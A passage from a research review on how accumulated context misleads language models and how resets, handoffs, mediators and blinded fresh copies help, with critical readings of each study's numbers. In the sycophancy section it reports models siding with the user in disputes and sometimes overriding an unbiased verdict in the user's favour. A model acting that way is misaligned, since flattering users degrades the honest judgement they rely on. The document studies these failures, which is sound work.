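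*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) is the study that addresses the objection most directly, and its title states its conclusion. The BCT loss would lead one to expect this result, since the target is always the answer without the cue, so training never favours following a good cue.

Chen and colleagues have better evidence that their models still use context. Before training, the final reply closely resembled the previous one whether the conversation had gone well or badly. After training, the resemblance stayed high in conversations that had led the original model to a correct answer and fell in those that had led it to a wrong one. The models also need the facts in the user's messages, so they cannot succeed by ignoring the whole conversation. In a separate test of summarising very long documents delivered over several turns, three of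 the four models covered more of the important content than before, and the fourth model's score fell by only half a point.

These controls don't cover cases where the model needs information from its own earlier replies, because the user's messages in the training tasks contain everything it needs. In a planning task, for example, the model might set a budget that the user accepts. A reference built only from the user's messages would omit that budget, so a reply that set a new one could receive a higher reward than a reply that kept it. Testing for this would require conversations in which the final answer depends on a decision the model made earlier.

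Developers can also train a model directly to distinguish outdated context from context it still needs. In *IACM-RL*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) generate conversations in which an assistant uses software tools and some of the context goes out of date. In some, the user changes an earlier request, so the assistant must stop using the old value. In others, the assistant must keep the result of one tool because the next tool needs it. The model keeps a record of the user's goals and settings, marks replaced values as "stale", and is rewarded partly for making the right tool calls. Zhu and colleagues report fewer errors from outdated context and the highest overall average among the methods they compared.

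Their training data can teach this distinction because the simulator records which values are still valid. For opinions and documents, developers would need examples whose reliability someone had checked independently. HealthContradict, the set of health questions with correct and misleading web pages, has such examples. Developers could use its two error rates to check whether a model trained to resist misleading pages had also become worse at learning from correct ones.

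## Experiments with resets in multi-turn tasks

Anyone can clear a model's context without access to its parameters, which training requires. To measure how much a reset improves a model's score, an experimenter needs a task in which the model receives the facts over several turns, and the score the same model gets when it receives them all at once.

### Sharded tasks

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, built such a test by cutting complete instructions into pieces, which they call shards. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and he needs 60. In the *sharded task*, the user first asks only how long Jay will take to get ready for the snowball fight, then gives the hourly rate, the target and the melting rate in later messages. A model that answers "three hours" before the user mentions melting then has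 to change its answer to five.

The researchers split 600 instructions into shards across six tasks: Python functions, database queries, calls to software tools, school arithmetic, captions for tables, and summaries of about twenty documents. GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed at most one shard per turn. The conversation ended when the model gave a correct answer or the shards ran out. The researchers ran each instruction ten times in each condition on fifteen models, producing more than 200,000 conversations.

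On average, the models scored 39% lower in these conversations than with the complete instruction. Models that received all the shards as a bulleted list in one message kept 95.1% of their original score, so splitting the instruction did little harm by itself. Strong and weak models lost similar shares of their scores, from about 34% for Llama 4 Scout to 50% for the small model OLMo-2. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost 36% and 39%.

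When the researchers split 31 instructions into two to eight shards, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini already did worse with two. Translation was an exception. A model translated a document about as well when it received two sentences at a time as when it received the whole text, since it could handle each piece separately.

Laban and colleagues divide the loss into two parts. A model's *aptitude* on an instruction is the 90th percentile of its ten scores, a measure of its best-case ability. Its *unreliability* is the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. From the complete to the sharded condition, aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability rose by 112%, so most of the loss appears as unreliability.

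Some of this split comes from the scoring. On four of the six tasks, each run scores either 0 or 100. If a model goes from solving an instruction in all ten runs to solving it in six, its aptitude stays at 100 and its unreliability rises from 0 to 100. A fall from seven successes to three changes neither number. The split does show that the models could still solve many of these tasks in conversation, but only on some attempts.

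Making the model's output less random did not fix its unreliability in sharded conversations. At the lowest randomness setting, GPT-4o's unreliability fell from 17.8 to 2.8 on complete instructions, but only from 41.0 to 31.8 in sharded conversations. It was still 29.7 when the simulated user was also at the lowest setting. Laban and colleagues explain that a single different token in an early reply can send the rest of the conversation in another direction.

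The problem persists in somewhat newer models. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, 2026) repeated the test on the four tasks with right and wrong answers, and put the shards in a logical rather than random order. GPT-5.2 averaged 91.1% with complete instructions and 48.5% with shards. (The paper gives the first average as 92.7%, which does not match its four task scores.) DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking fell from 94.7% to 60.8%. Both models are older than GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which Jhang tested for anchoring, so these results may not hold for current models.

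### The effect of early guesses

Laban and colleagues attribute much of the loss to early guesses. On the programming and arithmetic tasks, conversations scored 30.9 on average when the model first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the turns, and 64.4 when it first did so in the last fifth. The experimenters did not control this timing, however, and some harder problems may also prompt early guesses. On the other four tasks, the models usually attempted an answer in the first turn, so this comparison was not possible.

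The answers also suggest that models build on their earlier attempts. Successive attempts grew longer on three of the four tasks examined. Even correct programs were 27% longer in sharded conversations than in single-turn ones (850 characters versus 668).

Two further conditions provide stronger evidence. In the *recap* condition, the user ends a sharded conversation by restating every shard in one message. In the *snowball* condition, the user restates all the earlier shards at every turn. These are the average scores on the four tasks with right and wrong answers:

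| Condition | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Complete instruction | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All shards in one list | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| Sharded | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| Sharded, restated at every turn | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| Sharded, with a final recap | 66.5 | 76.6 |

The final recap and the single list give the model the same facts in one message, but the recap follows the earlier conversation, which stays in the context. GPT-4o scored 14.3 points lower with that conversation present, and GPT-4o-mini 17.9 points lower, even though the recap condition also gave credit for any correct answer before the recap. The earlier replies added no evidence, so this is over-reliance on context, possibly combined with the effect of a longer prompt. For both models, restating the facts recovered roughly half of the points lost to sharding.

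Laban and colleagues therefore advise users to start again when a conversation goes badly. They suggest first asking the model, "Please consolidate everything I've told you so far", and pasting the result into a new conversation. This is a reset with a handoff, and because the request covers only what the user said, it should help keep the model's guesses out. They base the advice on the list condition, where the handoff was complete because the researchers had written it, but a handoff written by a model may leave something out.

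The simulated conversations differ from real ones, so they could overstate or understate the loss. Laban and colleagues think they understate it, because the simulated user always eventually supplies everything the model needs. Liu and colleagues point out that the simulated user also fails to correct the model's wrong assumptions. A real user who read that Jay needed three hours might immediately mention the melting.

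### How ERGO resets a conversation

Khalid, Jeyaganthan and colleagues (2025), in *ERGO*, automated the reset and used the model's uncertainty to decide when to carry it out. Their measure of uncertainty is entropy, which is low when one token has nearly all the probability and high when many tokens are plausible. The method has six steps:

1. For each token position *i* in a reply, a program calculates the entropy of the model's probabilities $P_i(v)$ over every token *v* in its vocabulary *V*:

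$$H_i = -\sum_{v \in V} P_i(v)\log P_i(v)$$

2. It averages this over the *n* tokens of the reply at turn *t*:

$$\bar H^{(t)} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} H_i$$

3. It subtracts the previous reply's average, and starts a reset if the rise exceeds a threshold τ:

$$\bar H^{(t)} - \bar H^{(t-1)} > \tau$$

4. The model receives the user's messages so far, without its own replies, and rewrites them as a single prompt.
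5. A fresh copy answers the rewritten prompt without seeing the conversation.
6. The conversation continues from the rewritten prompt and the new answer.

With natural logarithms, a choice between two tokens has an entropy of 0.33 if their probabilities are 90% and 10%, and 0.69 if they are equally likely. For GPT-4o, the threshold for a reset was a rise of 0.3 in average entropy from one reply to the next. The program would reset the conversation after a rise from 0.20 to 0.55, but not after a rise from 0.20 to 0.45.

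Khalid and colleagues set each model's threshold using about 80 examples of sharded arithmetic. They chose a percentile of the observed rises that roughly matched the model's single-turn ability on these problems. GPT-4.1 solves about 90% of them, so its threshold was the 90th percentile, and only the largest tenth of rises would trigger a reset. Llama-3.1-8B's threshold was near the 65th percentile, a rise of just 0.03. Each model kept the same threshold on every task.

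They tested five models on all of Laban and colleagues' tasks except summarising. These are the published averages for two of the models:

| Condition | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Single turn | 73.8 | 79.2 |
| Sharded | 44.3 | 51.4 |
| Sharded, restated at every turn | 54.0 | 57.4 |
| Sharded, with a final recap | 57.7 | 66.3 |
| ERGO | 71.8 | 75.6 |

Two of the GPT-4o figures need adjusting. The single-turn score of 79.2 comes from the bulleted list, and the original instructions averaged 82.8 on the same tasks. ERGO's five task scores average 74.1, not the published 75.6. ERGO recovered 87% of the loss from sharding by the published figures and 72% by the adjusted ones, which is still more than the recap recovered.

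The size of the gain depended on the task. GPT-4o's score rose from 42.3 to 95.7 on database queries but only from 20.5 to 27.0 on table captions, where Llama-3.1-8B's score fell slightly. Khalid and colleagues report that Llama had trouble rewriting prompts that contained whole tables, so its handoffs were poor. They add that OpenAI reveals only the 20 most likely tokens at each position, which makes the entropy estimates for its models less precise, especially in short replies.

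### When to reset

To test whether measuring entropy is necessary, or whether a reset might help whenever it happens, Khalid and colleagues compared ERGO against resetting at random moments and resetting after every five shards. They used only Llama-3.1-8B, on 50 questions from each of three tasks.

On the database task, ERGO gained 40.0 points over the sharded baseline with 96 resets, and the fixed schedule gained 26.1 points with 44. ERGO gained more in total but less per reset (0.42 points against 0.59). It may have done better because it reset the conversation at better moments or because it reset more than twice as often. A fair comparison would give both methods the same number of resets.

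The tool-calling task is better evidence that ERGO's timing of resets helps, because ERGO used fewer resets there than either alternative. It gained 12.5 points with 41 resets, compared with 8.5 for the fixed schedule and 4.5 for random resets. But the task had 50 questions, each run three times, so differences this size could easily be due to chance.

More resets did not always help. When Khalid and colleagues lowered Llama's threshold to zero, so that any rise in entropy triggered a reset, the results were the same or worse. Raising it to 0.08 produced the fewest resets and the smallest gains. They suggest that repeated rewriting gradually loses details of the user's request, which would make very frequent resets harmful.

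Entropy is also an imperfect sign of over-reliance, because a model can be confident about a mistake. If the model in Chen and colleagues' example gave high probability to every token as it applied the invented insurance, its entropy might not rise and no reset would follow. Khalid and colleagues showed, for one model, that changes in entropy were almost unrelated to changes in reply length, but they do not report how often a reset followed an actual mistake.

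### Doubts about the size of ERGO's gain

Khalid and colleagues took their single-turn and sharded scores from the earlier paper instead of rerunning those conditions. They sampled 100 questions per task (50 for captions) and used the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, while Laban and colleagues had used the November version. Differences between the two studies could therefore be mistaken for an effect of the resets.

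The low number of resets is another reason for doubt. GPT-4o had about one reset per 51 shards, and a question has about six shards, so 100 questions would have roughly 12 resets. Even if every reset had turned a failure into a success, the average would have risen by about 12 points, which is about half of the reported gain. The same calculation also leaves part of the gain unexplained for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o-mini. This calculation assumes that the published reset rate was computed from all the tasks pooled together. If it is an average of separate rates for each task, the true number of resets could be higher.

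A conversation also counts as successful if any reply in it is correct, although in ordinary use nobody tells the user which of several answers was right. This rule gives both ERGO and the sharded baseline several chances to succeed, while the single-turn condition allows only one attempt. The difference matters where ERGO appears to beat single-turn performance. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, scored 52.0 on programming with ERGO and 21.2 with the bulleted list. Khalid and colleagues suggest that ERGO combines the clarity of a single turn with the benefits of working step by step. But if each attempt had a 21.2% chance of success, at least one of three independent attempts would succeed 51% of the time.

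ERGO's reported 35.3% reduction in unreliability could also result solely from using fewer runs. Khalid and colleagues ran each question three times, whereas the baseline used ten runs. With the usual method of interpolating percentiles, a question that a model solves half the time has an expected unreliability of about 98 over ten runs but only 60 over three. Fewer runs also make the best case look worse, which lowers measured aptitude, so they cannot explain the reported 24.7% improvement in aptitude.

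Finally, each reset both removes the model's replies and rewrites the user's messages. To separate the effects of these changes, an experimenter could delete the replies and leave the user's messages unchanged, or add the rewritten prompt to the end of the old conversation. Researchers have since tried removing past replies from real chats. Laban and colleagues' recap resembles the second option, and its partial success suggests that restating the request and removing the old conversation both help.

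### Rewriting the user's intent

Liu and colleagues also rewrite the request, but they use a second model, the *mediator*, to do it. The mediator reads the whole conversation, including the assistant's replies, and writes a complete request in the user's voice. The assistant then answers from that request alone, so this is also a reset with a handoff.

The mediator follows a short list of rules. Another model writes them by comparing failed conversations with the complete instructions that would have succeeded, using five examples from each task. Under one rule, the mediator collects the facts the user supplied and ignores the AI's responses, which keeps the AI's earlier guesses out of the handoff.

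| Model | Complete instruction | Sharded | With mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1 | 48.5 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 |

The mediator recovered between 57% and 62% of the loss. Liu and colleagues also tested two alternatives with GPT-4o-mini. A plain summary of the conversation scored 54.7, and Mem0, which stores facts about the user and retrieves them later, scored 56.5. Both were only slightly better than the sharded baseline, so the benefit of a handoff seems to depend heavily on how it is written.

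They also argue that larger models and better training cannot solve the problem alone. Their argument divides the probability of a response *R* to a conversation *C* according to what the user might intend, *I*:

$$P(R \mid C) = \sum_{I} P(R \mid I)\,P(I \mid C)$$

The first factor is how the model responds when the intent is clear, and the second is how well it infers the intent from the conversation. Liu and colleagues argue that users leave out so much that the conversation does not determine what they want, so a larger model can only get better at guessing what an average user would mean. They add that guessing early is a reasonable strategy for a model trained to be helpful, because the alternative is to keep asking questions.

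The argument is sound for the opening turns, when the necessary facts are missing, but by the last turn of a sharded task the user has supplied all of them. Models that received the same shards as a list kept 95.1% of their score, so very little was missing. The mediator's success also suggests this, because it works from the same conversation and a few general rules. Liu and colleagues themselves write that the model usually has the facts but fails to determine how the user intends to apply them. Better training could plausibly correct that failure, and Chen and colleagues' trained models did improve on sharded tasks.

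Their empirical support is also weaker than it appears. They describe a nearly constant degradation of about 60% across models of different sizes and take this as evidence that scale makes no difference. In Laban and colleagues' results, however, about 60% is the share of the score that models *kept*, and it ranged from 50.5% to 66.1%. The rough stability of that share suggests that greater size had not solved the problem for the models available in early 2025, but it does not prove that larger models in the future cannot solve it.

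### Branching before a detour

A user can sometimes keep misleading material from entering the main conversation. *Context Branching for LLM Conversations* (Chickmagalur Nanjundappa and Maaheshwari, 2025) borrows from version control, the software programmers use to save and restore earlier states of their code. The user saves the conversation at a checkpoint, explores an idea in a separate branch, and then returns to the checkpoint. She can also copy selected messages from the branch into the main conversation as a handoff.

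For example, a programmer trying to speed up a Python program might wonder about rewriting part of it in Rust. She can discuss Rust in a branch and then continue with Python from the saved point. If the Rust discussion produced a useful idea about reading files, she can bring back only that message.

The experiment used 30 invented programming scenarios. Each had five or six turns about a problem, then three irrelevant detours, then a final question about the original problem. GPT-4 answered the question either with the detours in its context or with only the opening discussion. Another GPT-4 session scored the answers from 1 to 10 without being told which context each came from.

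Branching reduced the context from 31 messages to 13 and raised the average score from 8.46 to 8.67. The answers scored higher for focus and for use of the relevant discussion, but their accuracy was almost unchanged, at 9.07 against 9.03. The paper reports an overall effect of 0.73 standard deviations, although its test statistic implies about 0.50. Twenty scenarios improved, nine stayed the same and one got worse.

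This test favours branching because the final question never depended on the detours. The experiment had no case like the Rust example, where a programmer who forgot to copy back the useful idea would lose it, and it did not test copying messages. Branching also keeps everything before the checkpoint, including any mistake the model had already made. It suits users who know in advance that they are about to digress, whereas ERGO and the mediator don't require users to plan ahead.

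### Finding and repairing the faulty turn

A full restart discards correct information along with the error. Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026), in *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, try to remove only the error. Their method, Loci, treats each exchange as an update that narrows the options the user might want. If a user booking a flight says "not before 6 p.m." and the assistant records "before 6 p.m.", that update excludes the flight the user wants, and every later suggestion will be wrong.

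When the user rejects a suggestion, Loci estimates the probability that each update was the faulty one. Let $\tilde\ell_i(x)$ be 1 if update *i* allows option *x* and 0 if it excludes it, and let *b(x)* be the probability that *x* is what the user wants, given the rejection. The probability that update *i* is wrong is then

$$c_i = \sum_x b(x)\,[1 - \tilde\ell_i(x)]$$

An option has a higher *b(x)* if it conflicts with fewer updates, since most updates are probably correct. Suppose three flights remain possible after the rejection. Two leave in the evening and conflict only with the recorded time, and one conflicts only with the recorded preference for a direct flight. If the updates are equally trustworthy and the flights equally likely at the start, each flight has probability 1/3. The recorded time is then wrong with probability 2/3, and the recorded preference for a direct flight is wrong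 with probability 1/3.

Loci removes an update that is very likely to be wrong, asks the user about one that is moderately suspect, and otherwise leaves the record unchanged. Morosini and colleagues measured how many more exchanges each method needed to reach the right answer after an initial failure. One comparison method checks the updates with the user, starting from the most recent.

| Method | Identifying one of 200 bird species | Twenty Questions in free conversation | Booking requirements |
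|---|---|---|---|
| Restart | 428 | 41.8 | 3.17 |
| Check the latest update first | 25.8 | 20.2 | 3.54 |
| Loci | 20.5 | 8.1 | 2.63 |

Restarting was by far the worst method in the guessing games but the second best for bookings, probably because a booking assistant can quickly ask for the price and area again, while a model playing a guessing game has to start its search over. New errors can also spoil the restarted game. In a controlled version of Twenty Questions, a restart added 16 exchanges when the experimenters set the chance of an error at 10% per update, and 122 when they set it at 50%.

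These restarts discarded the user's answers as well as the assistant's interpretations. ERGO keeps the user's messages, so the results do not show that its resets would be equally harmful. But keeping only those messages could also lose needed information in Twenty Questions, where they may be little more than "yes" and "no", which mean nothing without the assistant's questions. Khalid and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out the assistant's replies can discard critical context in open-ended conversations. The mediator receives both the user's and the assistant's messages, so it could in principle preserve the questions.

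When Llama-3.1-8B tried to find its own mistake by choosing which of its updates to check, recovery took longer than when Loci chose. Loci's choices reduced the number of exchanges by 41.1% on average. Morosini and colleagues suggest that whatever caused the model's misinterpretation may also affect its diagnosis.

Loci requires a finite list of what the user might want, a user whose goal stays the same, and a clear rejection of the wrong answer. Many conversations do not meet these conditions. A flight search can meet all three, but a request for a business plan cannot, because nobody can list every possible plan. The experiments also assumed that users answer checking questions correctly.

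### Resets to a balanced context

None of these five papers tests a reset to a deliberately balanced context. ERGO's comparison included periodic resets, but the context carried over contained only the user's requirements. There is little to balance in sharded tasks, because everything the user says is true and relevant.

If a user pastes in three articles that support one view, a handoff built from her messages would carry all three into the new context. The reset would remove any verdict the model had already given, but the material would still be one-sided. Adding articles from the other side would balance it, though this could also make a well-supported view look doubtful.

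An experiment would need four versions of the same conversation: one that continues unchanged, one that continues with opposing material added, one with a plain reset, and one with a reset that includes the opposing material. Comparing the two reset versions would measure the effect of including opposing material in a reset. The effect of resetting when opposing material is present could be measured by comparing the two versions that contain it. HealthContradict's opposing web pages would be suitable material.

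## Experiments with fresh copies: judgements, beliefs and goals

Experimenters can mark each reply to a sharded task right or wrong because the answer is known. Judgements such as whether to approve a loan or which neighbour is right about an overhanging tree have no known answer, but experimenters can still compare a model's judgement with one a fresh copy makes without the suspect context. The original model can also read the copy's answer before making the final decision.

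### Decisions about people

Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, used this comparison to study bias. They took 65 yes/no decisions, such as whether to award someone a scholarship, in which "yes" always favoured the person. Varying the person's gender (male or female) and race (Asian, Black, Hispanic or white) produced 520 prompts. Another 65 prompts were blinded, so they left out gender and race and referred to the person as "they". The models were GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model.

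The decisions came from an older dataset by Tamkin and colleagues, in which versions of the same scenario often differed in more than race or gender. It described 60-year-old military recruits as anything from "young" to "elderly", depending on the group. Christian and Mazor therefore wrote one template per decision and changed only the words for race and gender and the grammar that depends on them.

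They measured each answer as the log-odds of yes, in units called *logits*. Each extra logit multiplies the odds by about 2.7, so a rise of 3.85 from even odds takes the probability of yes to 98%. The table gives the average distance, in either direction, from the blinded answer:

| What the model received | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Race and gender, no further instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
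| Instruction not to discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Instruction to ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Question about what it would decide if it did not know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Redacted scenario beside the original | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every attempt to correct the models moved their answers further from the blinded ones. In the last condition, the user asked for a version without race or gender, and the researchers inserted a correct one as the model's reply. The user then told the model to think only about that version. GPT-4.1's answer was still almost twice as far from its blinded answer as it was with no instruction.

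A large distance can leave the decision unchanged. Moving from 3 logits to 10 raises the probability of yes from 95% to 99.995%, but the answer is yes either way. The GPT-4.1 figures are approximate because the researchers had to substitute a value when "yes" or "no" was not among the 20 tokens whose probabilities OpenAI reveals.

### Equal treatment can hide a shift

The instructions slightly reduced the differences between groups, but both models still favoured Black people under all three instructions. With the redacted scenario in the context, neither model showed a significant effect of race or gender, even though the answers were far from the blinded ones.

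Suppose a model's log-odds of approving a loan are 1 when it is blinded and 5 for every applicant after an instruction. The model treats all groups alike, but its answers have moved by 4 logits and it now approves almost everyone. A bank that compared only the approval rates of different groups would miss this shift. Something similar happened in the experiment, where both models became more likely to answer yes when told to ignore race and gender.

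The wording may cause some of this shift. Asking what a model *would have* decided, rather than what it decides, could change the answer even if the scenario never mentioned race. Adding the same instructions to the blinded scenarios would show how much of the shift comes from the wording.

The models also overcorrected, as Jhang's models did when told to ignore a known outcome. In the scholarship scenario, GPT-4.1 favoured male applicants by 0.67 logits by default. When asked what it would decide without knowing their race and gender, it disfavoured them by 1.95 logits.

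### Why a fresh copy is blind

When a model is told to ignore something in its context, *c*, it has to estimate the answer it would give without it, $p(y \mid x)$, while *c* is still there. People have the same difficulty. In hindsight bias, for example, people who know how something turned out cannot accurately reconstruct what they would have expected beforehand.

A fresh copy receives *x* without *c*, so it answers directly from $p(y \mid x)$ and does not have to estimate it. If the text contains no trace of race or gender, they cannot affect the answer, however well or poorly the model follows instructions. A human judge who has seen the applicant's name cannot go back to judging without that knowledge.

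The copy still keeps everything in its parameters, so if a model learned an election result in training, a new context will not remove it. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) tested nine models on 470 forecasting questions that had already been settled, and told them to use only knowledge from before a certain date. This instruction did not make the models do equally well on questions settled before and after their training data ended.

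A fresh copy can also receive a prompt that reveals the information it was not meant to see. Christian and Mazor gave both models a tool for sending a prompt to a fresh copy. The models rarely used it unless told to ignore race and gender, and with that instruction Qwen used it in 30% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 24%. GPT-4.1 never named the person's race or gender in these prompts, but it left gendered pronouns in 33% of them and Qwen in 78%. Sometimes a model sent the scenario without the question, as if the copy could see the rest of the conversation.

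The researchers therefore wrote the redactions themselves for the main test and measured whether each model accepted the copy's verdict. If *b* is the probability that the copy answers yes, the final probability of yes is

$$b \times p(\text{yes} \mid \text{copy answered yes}) + (1-b) \times p(\text{yes} \mid \text{copy answered no})$$

Suppose the copy answers yes 80% of the time, and the model then answers yes 95% of the time after a yes and 10% after a no. The model's overall probability of answering yes is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.78, or 78%, close to the copy's 80%.

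When the copy's verdict was available, the models' answers were closer to the blinded ones than they were by default, and no group had a significant advantage. This result partly follows from the design, because the copy's answer is also the standard of comparison, so a model that always repeated it would have a distance of zero. The more informative result is that the models usually accepted the verdict, although they still had the applicant's race and gender in their context.

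### Disputes in which the user is a party

Christian and Mazor also tested sycophancy with 60 disputes, such as one between roommates over when to wash the dishes. Every prompt contained both sides' accounts in full. The researchers changed only which account the user claimed as her own and which came first, so a model that judged by content would support the same side each time.

Both models favoured the user's side. Qwen's support for a given side was 16.10 logits higher when that side was the user's than when it was the other party's, and GPT-4.1's was 9.34 logits higher. If support rises for the user's side as much as it falls for the other party's, GPT-4.1 would side with the user about 99% of the time in a dispute it would otherwise consider evenly balanced.

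Qwen's bias stayed above 11 logits under every instruction. GPT-4.1 had a smaller but still significant bias towards the user when told to ignore the user's identity, or to answer as if it did not know who the user was. Telling it not to be sycophantic reversed the bias, to 5.94 logits against the user.

For the blinded version, the researchers replaced "my side" and "their side" with random letters, such as Person D and Person Q. GPT-4.1 accepted the copy's verdict in 79% of cases and Qwen in 85%. Bias towards the user fell far below its level under any of the instructions alone, but it did not disappear, because the models accepted favourable verdicts more readily:

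| Verdict of the blinded copy | Accepted by Qwen2.5-7B (%) | Accepted by GPT-4.1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| For the user | 94 | 83 |
| Against the user | 89 | 76 |

(The Qwen figures are inconsistent, because an overall rate of 85% cannot lie below both of its parts.)

Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes "knowingly sycophantic", because they had an unbiased verdict and overrode it. GPT-4.1's results suggest a more cautious reading. It overrode 24% of the verdicts against the user but also 17% of those in her favour, so sycophancy isn't needed to explain most of its overrides. The remaining 7-point difference could be unintentional if the words "my side" still biased the final answer, as an anchor would. The models answered in one word, so they gave no reasons that might show whether the difference was intentional.

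Unlike an instruction, the procedure leaves a record of the blinded verdict, so a user who is shown it next to the final one can see when they differ and ask why. To eliminate the remaining bias, a developer could use the copy's verdict directly or, as Christian and Mazor suggest, redact the conversation and let the blinded model continue it.

### Hidden facts in newer models

GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B are old, and the best current models are much better at setting aside a stated fact. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) tested this ability with fictional characters. One scene has two mechanics talking in Spanish about a mirror hidden in the warehouse, within earshot of a character who doesn't speak the language. If a companion then asks the character about the conversation, the model should reply as someone who understood none of it, although the model itself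 can read Spanish.

Each scene has a twin that hides a different object in a different place. Zhang subtracts the share of replies that mention the twin's fact from the share that mention the scene's own fact, which cancels out lucky guesses. A score of 0 means no leak, and 100 means that every reply reveals the secret. These are the scores when the companion asked what was said:

| Model | Speech in an unknown language | Speech marked as inaudible |
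|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Grok 4.7 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.6 | 9.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 26.0 | 8.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 71.2 | 78.3 |
| Average of 11 smaller open-weight models | 82 | 87 |

Most of the open-weight models revealed the secret even though they could correctly state, when asked separately, what the character was able to hear and understand. Adding four neutral exchanges after the event did not stop the leaks, so changing the subject is not a substitute for clearing the context.

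Good results also depended on the format of the prompt. In another set of scenes, Zhang changed the system prompt, character description, layout and question together, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 0 to 21 and Claude Sonnet 5.5's from 0.5 to 13. It is also easier to check whether a model kept a secret than whether it judged without bias. A reader can see whether a reply mentions the warehouse, but knowledge of an applicant's race can shift a probability without leaving any trace in the text.

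Removing the secret from the input stopped the leaks in every open-weight model tested. Zhang replaced each hidden event with the part the character could observe, such as a person putting something away. The average leak score across four kinds of hidden information fell from 60.7 to zero, and the models used permitted facts as often as before. Deleting the whole event also stopped the leaks, but the characters then reported its observable part in only 32% of replies, compared with 100% after the replacement. A handoff that cuts whole passages to remove one misleading detail could lose useful facts in the same way.

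Models were less reliable when they did the filtering themselves. Zhang asked them to list what the character could perceive and then answer from the list, which reduced leaks by about 65% on average. But when the character could not understand the speech, GLM-4.7-Flash included the secret in 91% of its lists, so it then answered from lists containing the fact they were meant to exclude.

### Reviewing finished work in a new session

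A fresh copy can also check work that a model has just produced. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write 30 programs, documents and presentation scripts, then inserted five errors into each. The same model then looked for errors under four conditions. Its F1 score, which has a maximum of 100%, combines the share of reported errors that were real with the share of real errors found.

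| Reviewer | F1 (%) |
|---|---|
| Fresh copy that sees only the work | 28.6 |
| Original session, one review | 27.1 |
| Fresh copy that also sees the original request | 23.8 |
| Original session, second review | 21.7 |

Only the advantage over the second review in the original session is statistically significant. The first version of Song's paper claimed an advantage over all three alternatives. The revised version excludes one run of the single review because Song could not confirm that its records were unedited model output, and two of the three advantages were then no longer significant. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reuses the data and points out that the comparison with a single review changes both the conversation and the visibility of the request.

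The small gain is plausible even if the old conversation does bias a reviewer, because a fresh copy has the same parameters as the model that did the work and will usually miss errors that the model cannot recognise. The fresh copy still missed about 60% of the errors that Song classed as critical.

### Beliefs after debate and reading

A redaction can target race, gender or the user's identity because each is a single fact, but in a long session a model's answers may shift because of everything that has accumulated in its context. Geng and colleagues measured such shifts by asking a model a question, having it debate or read, and then asking the question again.

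For the debates, they chose 30 moral dilemmas and 30 safety questions on which two models initially disagreed, and had the models argue for ten rounds. In another condition, one model tried to persuade the other, using facts and data in the version shown here. For reading, they used 51 political questions, such as whether to support stricter gun control, and gave the models texts of up to 80,000 words by or about political figures and thinkers. In the research condition, the models found their own material on the web. The table gives the percentage of stated beliefs that changed:

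| Model | Debate | Persuasion with facts | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 72.7 | 13.5 | 1.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 27.2 | 18.4 | 10.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4 | 37.8 | 12.2 | 10.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 24.4 | 6.7 | 5.3 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 | 10.8 |

Reading moved the models less than debate did, but the two tests used different questions. The debates used only questions on which models disagree, and a model may be easier to move on those than on gun control. Some of the smallest changes could be due to chance.

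The models' actions changed too. After debate, Claude Sonnet 4 changed 24.9% of its stated beliefs but 40.0% of its choices in related practical tasks. Asking a model for its opinion is therefore not a reliable way to find out whether a long session has affected its work. Under persuasion, stated beliefs shifted within the first few rounds, while the change in actions kept growing. A reset after ten rounds would come too late to prevent the early shifts.

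To find out which parts of the reading mattered, Geng and colleagues blanked out the sentences closest in meaning to each question, with inconsistent effects. After reading conservative texts with 200 sentences blanked, Grok 4 still changed its answer in 90% of the cases they examined. They acknowledge that their measure of closeness was crude, but the result suggests that deleting the obviously relevant passages may not undo a shift caused by the text as a whole.

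A full reset would undo the change. These sessions did not change the models' parameters, so a model asked the question again in an empty context answers from the same distribution, $p(y \mid x)$, as at the start. This follows from how the models work, but Geng and colleagues did not test it. It would not hold if a memory feature carried notes from the old session into the new one.

Restoring the earlier belief is not always an improvement. In one of the dilemmas, artists want to stage a performance in a public square without permits for amplified sound and projections. A model that first sides with the artists may change its position after it is given a good argument about crowds next to a bus lane. The dilemmas have no agreed answers, so there is no particular reason to think the first reply is right. On the safety questions, a shift from fulfilling a harmful request to refusing it would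 be an improvement.

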